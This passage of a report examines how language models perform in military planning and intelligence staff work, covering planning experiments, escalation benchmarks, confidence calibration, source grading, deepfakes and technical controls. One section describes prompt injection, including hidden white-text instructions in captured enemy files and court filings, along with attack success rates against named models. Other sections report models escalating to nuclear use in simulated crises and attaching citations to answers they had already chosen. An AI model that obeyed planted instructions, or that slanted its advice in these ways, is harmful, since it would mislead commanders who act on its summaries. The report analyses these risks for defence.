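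In the second experiment, human staff and AI tools matched aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. The staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which is about 400 times as fast per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run the programme, said that not all of the AI's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, along the lines of choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to write the software, and the general expected later versions to do better.

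The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, said the software in the same experiment was as accurate as people. This is compatible with the general's remark, since people also produce plans that don't work. The department added that one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If 70 percent were valid, 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 invalid ones, and no staff could find them all in the time the software saved.

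Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's official results from the third experiment, in September 2025. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool reached 97 percent, and the tools could generate plans in under a minute. The organisers saw no hallucinations.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, acknowledged the experiment's limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, put them under stress and allowed them one hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, and people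 forgot parts of it under pressure, but the software did not. The company that made the winning tool had also reworked the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could use them.

The 97 percent figure is for the best of seven teams' tools, while the 48 percent figure is for human performance in general. The best human crew might have done much better than 48 percent, and the worst tool much worse than 97, but the Air Force hasn't published either number. It also hasn't made clear how much of the winning tool was a language model and how much was conventional software. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually. It is therefore hard to tell from the result whether anyone had fixed the previous experiment's problem with sensors and weather.

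Later experiments have added little evidence about reliability. In May 2026 the Air Force joined several tools into one workflow. An air battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said the team could complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and gave no error rates. Another official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes the most recent DASH event but does not compare people's accuracy with the software's.

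### Why AI can beat a staff and still leave out so much

The DASH and MA-Bench results are compatible because the two teams set the software different tasks. The DASH organisers set a defined problem, such as how to protect a drifting ship, and judged whether each proposed answer would work. The MA-Bench experts wanted the model to define the problem itself from documents that partly contradicted one another, and they deducted marks for everything it left out. A plan can be tactically valid even if it misreads the situation. For example, a plan to strike the six trucks could include the right aircraft and enough fuel even if the trucks are carrying scaffolding.

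The inputs also differed. DASH's best tool used data that its developers had cleaned and reorganised, which headquarters in a real crisis seldom have anyone free to do. The models in MA-Bench received the documents as the experts wrote them, including unconfirmed reports and mismatched figures.

A model can outperform a human staff and still produce a plan with large gaps. Suppose a tired staff with one hour would meet 40 percent of MA-Bench's requirements. A model that met 59 percent would do much better, but would still miss 41 percent of what the commander needed. The staff's 40 percent is hypothetical because nobody has measured the real figure, but DASH's 48 percent shows that people working quickly on unfamiliar problems can do badly. A rested staff with a week to work might do far better.

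Air Force planners list 13 steps for producing a plan that units can carry out, and generating courses of action is one of them. A strong result at that step can't make up for a gap in the mission analysis before it, such as the missing 40-tonne bridge. Ohlund said that none of the tools in the third experiment was ready for operational use.

### Whether models lean towards escalation

A plan can be free of these errors and still be biased. Researchers have worried most about bias toward escalation, where a model recommends using or threatening more force than the situation calls for.

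In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 percent for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from minimal to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

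These models were playing to win a game against an opponent, whereas a staff officer asks for advice. A model that plays a ruthless leader may still give a planner a careful answer. But Payne's deadline result is relevant to anyone who writes prompts in a headquarters, because nearly all work there has a deadline.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to staff advice. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action for a named state. In 76 escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended use in 2 percent or more of its answers.

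The models' choices varied widely with the state they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference could be bias or could reflect real differences in doctrine, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so their figures can't show that the models are more warlike than a human adviser.

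There is a little evidence on how models compare with people. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models responded to a US–China crisis significantly more aggressively than national security experts did. In the War College's exercise on 1 July, the students' final policy was also far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Both findings concern older models, and the second comes from a single exercise. Some models probably do favour force, but how strongly the newest ones do is unknown.

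Language models' tendency to escalate may be easy to reduce. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day war game in which a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations, and they scored each action by how escalatory it was. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57 percent. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, cut it by up to 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict such models in national security are therefore premature.

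One small model in one game is weak evidence for that. The scoring also ignored whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to an invader could have scored very well. And if a short instruction can make advice milder, an officer could also write one that makes it harsher, perhaps without meaning to. The larger models that Jensen and colleagues tested were less affected by changes to the prompt. Telling them that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike clearly increased nuclear choices in three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and made no clear difference in the other five.

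The same models were much less consistent when Jensen and colleagues repeated a question. They asked each model each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once sees one recommendation and the reasons given for it, with no sign that another run might have produced a different recommendation.

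Asking a model the same question five times would reveal the disagreement among its answers, but five matching answers don't prove the advice is good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these prompts, giving the same answer every time for 72 percent of them, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

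## Grading sources and confidence when a model has combined them

Asking a model the same question five times tests its consistency but reveals little about the evidence behind its answer. Intelligence staffs recorded the strength of evidence long before language models existed. They grade each report when it arrives and use a fixed list of words to express how likely a conclusion is. Both methods depend on the writer knowing which reports the conclusion came from.

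### The Admiralty code

NATO forces commonly grade a report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. People often call this system the Admiralty code. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 2-00* gives these grades:

| Letter | How reliable the source is | Number | How credible the information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
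| B | Usually | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

Analysts have to judge a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information, because good sources make honest mistakes and poor ones are sometimes right. An improbable report from a usually reliable source gets a grade of B5. A report graded F6 may still be valuable, but there is too little evidence to judge it, so whoever uses it has to evaluate it.

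For a person or an organisation, the letter depends largely on how accurate the source's earlier reports were and how well they matched other sources. For a sensor, it depends on what the equipment can and can't do. In the river case, an analyst might give the patrol's message a B2, because the patrol has a good record and its message fits the drone image.

Even the official tables differ slightly. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, a draft from the 2010s, a rating of 1 means "completely credible", with no mention of other sources.

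### Words for likelihood and confidence

The American rules grew out of a famous failure. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a badly flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. It was one of several estimates that used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies.)

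Under Directive 203, analysts describe the quality of their sources and separate information from assumptions and judgements. They express likelihood in set terms, each with a percentage range. They must not combine likelihood and confidence level in the same sentence, since "we have low confidence that the enemy will probably cross" is hard to interpret.

British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that they express probability in words because an exact figure such as 55 percent would look too precise for a judgement that rarely rests on numerical data. A fixed scale also discourages words such as "might", which suggest a judgement without stating one. Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis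 and how complex or changeable the situation is. British defence intelligence products must use the yardstick, but the confidence rating is optional.

The scales don't quite match:

| Term | US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | NATO draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly (US: very) unlikely | 5–20% | about 10–20% | under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | about 25–35% | 10–40% |
| Likely | 55–80% | about 55–75% | 60–90% |
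| Highly (US: very) likely | 80–95% | about 80–90% | over 90% |

A British analyst who writes "highly unlikely" means a chance of 10 to 20 percent, while a reader using the NATO draft would take it to mean less than 10 percent. An officer can find out which scale a report used, but a model that merges a British report with a NATO one may copy both phrases without saying which report each came from.

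### Why a model's summary has no grade of its own

It is hard to assign a language model a reliability letter because its reporting history would have to cover the same version of the model doing the same task with the same kind of document. An update could make that history obsolete.

The comparison with a sensor is more promising, because a headquarters can test a model and measure its error rate. But a sensor collects new information, while a summarising model reworks what other sources collected. The model's error rate shows how often its summaries depart from the documents, not whether the patrol really saw bridge sections. Grading the whole summary F would discard the patrol's B, even if it might seem cautious.

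When a model merges reports with different grades, a single grade may not fit the result. Suppose a report graded B2 says the enemy has moved bridging equipment east, and an unreliable informant's report, graded E4, says the enemy will cross tonight. Given both, a model writes, "The enemy has moved bridging equipment east and will cross tonight." Grading that sentence B2 would overstate the evidence for the crossing, while E4 would understate the evidence for the equipment's movement. Staff cannot average the two grades because they are categories rather than quantities.

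The combined sentence also can't be more probable than its weaker half:

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

If the claim about the trucks has an 80 percent chance of being true and the claim about tonight has a 30 percent chance, the combined sentence has at most a 30 percent chance. Yet it reads as confidently as the patrol's message alone. A simple but tedious fix is to split the sentence in two and keep each report's grade with its own half.

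### What a model's stated confidence is worth

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that when a model is asked how sure it is, its reply is just more generated text, because models learn how people express confidence rather than how often their own answers are right. This position paper promotes a different kind of model for numerical work, and stressing the weakness helps its case. Measurements support a milder version of its argument.

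ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models for their confidence and scored the replies with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

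Suppose, for example, that someone guesses at random on questions with four options and states 25 percent confidence each time. Their average Brier score is about 0.19, where lower is better. A model that gets 70 percent of the questions right but always claims to be certain scores 0.30. The guesser's stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely, even though the model answers far more questions correctly.

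Stated confidence can still help a staff decide what to check first. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it judged it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each a probability of success, then attempted the 87 that survived an audit. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This ranking is useful, especially since the model had already excluded the problems it rated hardest. But the percentages can be wrong even when the ranking is good. A model that stated 95 percent for every success and 90 percent for every failure would rank them perfectly, even if it failed half the time.

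Models showed a similar pattern with specialist vocabulary, which is common in military documents. *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) found that four models tended to report lower confidence when they got a term wrong, but their confidence stayed high overall, so a translator couldn't rely on it to decide whether a particular term was correct.

Confidence ratings from small models are less reliable than those from larger ones. Models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) output near-maximum ratings more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not their answers are right, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). This could matter to a deployed headquarters that has lost its connection and runs a small model on its own computers.

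The weakness may be fixable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to their stated confidence. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity so that stated confidence followed this information, calibration improved considerably. This is evidence against the strongest version of the "just more text" argument. The method is little help to a headquarters that rents a commercial model, though, because customers usually can't access its internals.

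Words for probability are even less precise. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how 19 models interpret 11 expressions of probability. Most translated consistently between words and numbers, but a few did no better than chance. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased disagreement between models. Two headquarters using different models could therefore get different interpretations of the same phrase. Including the official probability yardstick in the prompt should help with the vocabulary, but the model could still choose the wrong word from it.

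*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people relied on an AI more or less depending on how confident it appeared.

Even a perfectly calibrated model could give a confidence figure for the wrong thing. If an officer asks how sure it is about the six trucks, "95 percent" might be the probability that its summary matches the patrol's message. That figure could be justified even if the patrol was wrong and the trucks were carrying scaffolding. The commander needs to know how likely the claim is to be true and how good the evidence for it is, so an analyst who knows the sources still has to assess both.

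### Official guidance on citing a model

American analysts have had rules for citing AI since 2 December 2024, when ODNI signed Intelligence Community Standard 206-01. According to Federal News Network, the standard covers public and commercial information, including AI-generated reporting, and applies to analysis that draws on all types of source.

Pangea Research explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source whose quality the reader must be able to judge. In *ICS 206–01*, Zubic says analysts should record the tool's name, its measured performance, where its training data came from, and the model's version and settings. When a data provider isn't the original source, the citation should also identify who created the data and any changes made to it.

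The standard also requires a source descriptor, a short note on the source's quality that accompanies details such as the author, title and date. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI, which consists of the name of a fictional platform and a prompt requesting a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The descriptor gives no model version, and a reader can't tell from it whether anyone opened the cited articles. The prompt alone isn't enough to recreate the report, so the analyst also needs to save the output.

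Treating the model as a source makes sense when it contributes an observation, such as identifying a tank in a satellite photograph. For a summary, an older rule is more useful. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts add a numbered citation wherever a specific judgement depends on a source. In the river summary, the citation would direct the reader to the patrol's message.

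There is still no settled way to check that a model's summaries meet these standards. A US Air Force intelligence unit has posed the problem as a research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. In Britain, *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* recommends that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets the yardstick, write guidance on expressing uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence. The decision-makers in that study were more willing to trust such intelligence when other sources that did not use AI corroborated it. This is sensible as long as the other sources are independent.

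### Counting one report twice

Suppose the staff thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the enemy will cross tonight, which is odds of 1 to 99. A report then arrives that is ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten:

1/99 × 10 = 10/99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%

A second report of the same strength, from a source with no connection to the first, multiplies them by ten again:

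1/99 × 10 × 10 = 100/99, a probability of 100/199, or about 50%

But suppose the second report is an AI rewording of the first. Once the first report exists, the software is just as likely to produce the rewording whether or not the enemy is coming. The general rule for the second report's multiplier is:

P(second report | first report, claim true) / P(second report | first report, claim false)

For a rewording, the top and bottom of the ratio are equal, so the multiplier is 1 and the probability should stay at 9 percent. A staff that counted the original and two rewordings as three independent reports would reach 91 percent and might well move the reserve.

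Many assessments are only partly independent of each other. If two analysts separately examine the same blurred photograph, the second opinion adds some evidence, because the first analyst may have made a careless mistake, but it adds less than a second photograph would. If the second opinion doubles the odds, the probability rises from 9 to about 17 percent.

Long before AI, agencies were passing on one another's reports until a single source looked like several, a problem military doctrine calls circular reporting. Copies that kept the original's phrases were fairly easy to recognise. A model can change the wording, order and length in seconds, so the copy looks like independent work.

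An analyst who mistakes a rewording of the patrol's message for a second source may also raise the message's Admiralty grade from 2, "probably true", to 1, "confirmed by other sources". The new grade then misleads everyone who reads it. A model can make the same error within one answer if it finds three documents based on the patrol's message and writes that "multiple reports" confirm the trucks.

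Staff can number every original observation and keep that number through each summary and rewrite. They can then count observations instead of documents, and ordinary software can do most of the counting. This is a better remedy than adding a second model. If two models both report that the patrol's message mentions six trucks, the staff has better reason to think the summary is faithful, but no new evidence about what was on the road.

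### When the source material is false

Even an accurate summary is wrong if its source is fake. Open-source collection is especially exposed to fakes because anyone can publish a photograph, a news article or a thousand social media posts. The Washington Times (2024) reported that US intelligence agencies were already asking in March 2024 for new methods and training to deal with AI-generated falsehoods.

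Some of the evidence comes from officials' experience. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that his staff had made AI fakes that outsiders probably couldn't have recognised. A counter-intelligence official quoted in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* said AI had "made deception scalable" and would undermine confidence in all intelligence gathering.

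A report in the AI Incident Database describes GoLaxy, a Chinese company that collects millions of social media posts and can quickly write replies that support the Chinese government's views. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, raises the possibility that China's counter-intelligence services could use generative AI to make open sources less valuable to foreign analysts.

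These accounts make the threat credible, but none reports what share of collected material is fake or how often a fake has changed an assessment.

Fakes can do damage without fooling anyone, because they also weaken genuine evidence. Suppose photographs of bridging equipment appear online in 50 percent of cases where an enemy is preparing to cross and 5 percent of cases where it isn't. Such a photograph multiplies the odds that the enemy is preparing to cross by ten. If the enemy plants fakes, so that photographs appear in 25 percent of the cases where it isn't preparing to cross, the multiplier falls to two. If the probability was 1 percent beforehand, a photograph now raises it to 2 percent instead of 9. This applies to genuine photographs too, unless analysts can tell them from the fakes.

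A model can make planted text harder to spot. An analyst who finds a claim on a week-old website with no named author has good reasons to doubt it. If a model summarizes the page, the summary may leave out those warning signs and present the claim alongside a trusted patrol's report in the same style.

Honest AI-written material can also make one source look like several. A news site may use a chatbot to rewrite another site's story, which creates two articles from one origin. A headquarters can create the same problem if it files AI summaries in the database that its model searches. The model may then use last month's summary to support this month's, unless the files clearly mark summaries as such.

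### A record for each statement

A usable provenance record has to follow individual statements, since one paragraph can mix a solid observation with a guess. The official standards already call for much of what it would contain. Here is how it might look for one line of the river summary, "The enemy has probably moved a bridging company east":

| Entry | Example | Error it would help to find |
|---|---|---|
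| Type of statement | Judgement, inferred from six trucks | A guess presented as fact |
| Sources, passages and grades | Patrol message, second line, B2; drone image, A3 | An invented or misquoted source |
| Time of each observation | Today 05:40; yesterday 18:15 | Information that is out of date |
| Separate origins | Two | Double-counting |
| Likelihood and scale | "Probably", UK yardstick, about 55–75% | A strengthened or undefined word |
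| Confidence and reason | Low; nobody has inspected the loads | A weak basis behind firm wording |
| Processing | Model version, prompt, documents supplied, saved output | A leading question or a lost caveat |
| Human check | Name, time, which sources the person opened, result | A statement that nobody checked |

The label "AI was used" would fill in only part of the processing entry. If one of 20 statements in the summary is wrong, a reader who sees only the label must check all 20 or trust them all. The full record lets the reader start with the statements that nobody has checked, or those that have a single origin and matter most to the decision.

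A more specific label is better but still limited. In its rules on AI, the UK Ministry of Defence states that an "AI/Human partnership" helped to produce the cover page and foreword, and that people alone wrote and reviewed the rest. This shows readers which parts to check, which is probably enough for a foreword because commanders won't base operational decisions on it. On an intelligence summary, the same statement would fill in only part of the table's entry on processing and leave the other entries blank.

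At two minutes a statement, a full record for a 20-line summary takes 40 minutes, which could cancel out the time the model saved. Software can log the model version, prompt and documents automatically, so people can concentrate on the grades and checks for the few statements that a decision depends on. The model shouldn't fill in the record from memory, because it could invent citations.

Secrecy complicates this because many readers aren't allowed to see the original intelligence. Intelligence staffs already write some reports with a "tear-line", below which the text is safe to share more widely. The shared part could keep the grade, the age of the information and the number of separate origins while hiding who or what the sources were. In the Chinese ship case, commanders who couldn't open the intercepts could still have seen that nobody had checked the claim about the cargo.

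The record covers only statements that appear in the text, so it wouldn't show that the model had left out the second patrol, which saw only civilian lorries.

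## Technical controls: what each one catches and misses

Checking every statement by hand is slow, so staffs want software to prevent some errors and catch others before an analyst reads the draft. These controls apply in a fairly fixed order, starting with the system that runs the model.

### Approved systems and access limits

A military can approve certain models, run them on networks it controls, decide which files they can open and forbid staff to paste official material into anything else. These controls prevent leaks, make tampering harder and keep out unvetted tools, but approved models can still produce false information.

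Staff also have to recognise the approved system. When GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether they had been hacked.

Access limits can also cause errors. If the planners' model in the river case can read intelligence reports but not the engineers' annex, it can't find the eastern bridge's 40-tonne limit, and its draft probably won't mention that a relevant document was out of reach. If the tool listed the collections it searched and those it couldn't open, the planners would at least know where to look themselves.

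### Instructions hidden in documents

When an officer asks a model to summarise a file, the software joins the request and the file into one piece of text, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. If the file contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it, a problem known as prompt injection. Programmers can prevent a similar problem in databases by marking input as data, so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models don't separate data from instructions in this way, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). So developers may never fully fix the problem.

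*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless experiment in which two AI assistants were given an algebra quiz to solve. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but could be extracted by software. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway. Their algebra was correct, so a check for wrong answers would have found nothing.

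Staffs are unusually exposed to hidden instructions because much of what they read comes from the enemy or the open internet. Suppose the enemy abandons a laptop containing a routine supply file, with an instruction in white text on a white background for any AI reader to leave out the western road. The AI's summary could be accurate in everything it mentions, and an analyst who opened the file to check it would see only the supply figures. Dekens (2026), in *When the Source Attacks Back*, warns open-source investigators about this kind of unnoticed failure, in which a model skips the one post that contradicts the rest and a team starts collecting information on the wrong person or place.

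People already hide instructions for AI in civilian documents. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a study that found hidden instructions in about 1 percent of 196,682 CVs. It also describes a plaintiff in Connecticut who scattered three-point white text through a court filing, telling any AI that read it to agree. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google counted 32 percent more malicious examples on the open web in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. An article on the Marine Corps Times website relays warnings from current and former officers that adversaries are likely to try the method on military chatbots. These warnings are forecasts, not reports of a known attack.

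The newest models resist prompt injection much better, though unevenly. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 43.9 percent, according to figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). A single attempt against Sol succeeded only 3.1 percent of the time, so an enemy who can plant many files has a better chance of success because each file is another attempt.

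In OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, its two models came out in the opposite order, with attacks succeeding on average 3.77 percent of the time against Sol and 2.94 percent against Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) adds that attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05 percent of the time. A headquarters that chose between the two models based on one test could easily pick the wrong one for its own documents.

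David C's main advice is to limit the damage by giving a model that is reading a stranger's text no more privileges than the stranger, so that it can't send files or run commands on the stranger's behalf. This helps less with summaries, because a model needs no privileges to mislead its reader. Forcepoint calls a browser AI "low-risk" if it can only summarise, which may be true for a shopper but not for a commander who moves troops based on a summary. Filters that block known phrases don't help much either, since an attacker can reword the instruction.

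Two simple precautions seem worthwhile. Software can read an image of the page as it would look in print, which removes most invisible text but leaves visible instructions in place. Staff can also process each captured file in a separate session, so an instruction in one file can't affect what the model writes about the others.

### Retrieval and citations

Most staff tools now use retrieval. Software searches a collection of documents, picks the passages closest to the question and gives them to the model, which cites them in its answer. The model then has less need to rely on memory. An officer can catch an invented source by trying to open it, but a real source cited for a claim it doesn't support is harder to catch, because the officer has to read the passage.

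On the open web, models often cite pages that don't support what they write. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from specialist forums to ten models with web search, then fetched the cited pages and had another model grade 761,495 citations. In 30.6 percent of them, the model's sentence misrepresented the page or had no basis in it. In 27.1 percent, the source was of an unsuitable type, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question.

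Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3 percent of citations but cited unsuitable ones in only 8.0 percent, while a Claude Haiku model had rates of 12.3 and 30.1 percent. In 19.8 percent of all citations, the only fault was the type of source, so a checker that tested only whether the page supported the sentence would have passed them.

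These rates don't transfer directly to a headquarters. Newer models have replaced those in the study, and some apparent fabrications may have arisen because the team fetched a different version of the page than the model had read. A staff that searches only its own graded reports should also have much less trouble with unsuitable sources, though the model can still misread a good report. Seo and colleagues found that the provider accounted for 88 to 96 percent of the variation in citation quality, and they attributed much of this to search infrastructure. A headquarters should therefore test the search software together with the model.

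A citation can also be correct even though the model never used the source. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains that a model may write an answer from memory, then attach a retrieved passage that fits. An earlier study found that up to 57 percent of citations were of this kind, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). This may be harmless for a single fact, since the passage does support the sentence, but it is more worrying for a judgement, because a model that looks for support after choosing an answer may well overlook evidence against it.

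Even perfect citations can't show what the search missed. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) combines the two problems in one score:

trustworthy coverage = share of claims that their cited sources support × share of the right sources that the answer cites

Suppose two patrol messages matter to the river summary, one about the six trucks and one from the patrol that saw only civilian lorries. A summary that cites only the first, and cites it correctly, gets 1.0 for support and 0.5 for finding the right sources, so its coverage is 0.5. Testers can calculate these scores because they know in advance which sources matter, but an analyst on duty usually doesn't know that.

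### Calculators, maps and simulations

Some errors disappear if an ordinary program does the calculation instead of the model. Donovan guessed a movement time in the Army War College's war game, but a model can instead write a request in a fixed format for a program to calculate the answer.

The program will always get the arithmetic right, but it depends on the model for the inputs. The reserve's whole column needs 2 hours and 36 minutes to reach the river. If the model reads 60 vehicles instead of 120, the program's answer will be 18 minutes too short. This error may be harder to notice than a wrong guess by the model, since people rarely question a calculator. The tool should print its inputs beside the result so that a planner can spot the wrong vehicle count.

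Map software can similarly compare a tank's weight with the limit of every bridge on a route. It would have caught the planners' missing 40-tonne bridge if someone had entered the limit in the database and the model had called the route check. If the check runs automatically on every plan, it no longer depends on the model to start it.

A simulation goes further and tests a whole plan against an opponent. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which one module writes operational plans and another simulates them against an adversary. Compared with a language model that planned in a single step, the system raised mission success by 19.4 percent and cut the average cost of the operation by 41.7 percent. Both gains were measured in simulation, where a planner that can revise its work against the simulator should do better than one that can't. They are little evidence of how a plan would handle features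 of a real battle that the simulator leaves out. A simulated attack on the six trucks would also treat them as bridging trucks, because the staff entered them that way.

### Checking by a second model

A second model can compare each sentence of a draft with the passage it cites, and do so in seconds. This can catch a dropped "possibly" or a wrong number of trucks. If the second model sees only the draft, it can judge only whether the text is plausible, so it can miss hallucinations, which are usually plausible.

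The more serious limitation is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56 (it would be about 0 for independent errors), and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. A staff that uses two models therefore can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong.

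The effect on a panel of checkers follows from a short formula, where n is the number of checkers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three models from three companies provided about as much evidence as 1.4 fully independent models would. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, only about one percentage point better than the average model alone.

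Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues built a mixed panel of eleven models that was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote of the three strong models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often than the three strong models, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent.

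Using models from different suppliers doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The models studied are old, but the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, so the problem may be getting worse as models improve.

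A different type of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic grader, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. The cause is unclear. The automatic graders may all have read the instructions too literally, or the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions.

A second model can still be useful. In the Chinese ship case, a model given the manifest would probably have caught an invented line about nuclear parts. It would have been less likely to catch a bad inference from real industrial pumps, because it might make the same mistake. A second model that reads the same captured file may also follow the same hidden instruction. Ordinary software is a more independent check where it can do the job, such as looking up each unit name in the official list of forces.

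### Records for later audit

The last control during use is a log of prompts, source documents, outputs and tool requests. It mainly helps limit the damage after an error, and does not prevent errors in a product still being written. If an analyst finds that one version of a model confuses two enemy brigades, the headquarters can search the log for every summary that mentions either brigade and warn the recipients. In the ship case, a log could have shown whether the chatbot or the analyst chose the intercepts.

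Logs can also help staff detect an attack in progress. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their method, so a run of failed tool requests may be an early sign. Someone has to review the logs to notice this, and a malicious instruction that only shifts the emphasis of a summary produces no failed requests. The log also needs strong protection, because it collects a headquarters' most sensitive questions in one place.

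### Testing before release

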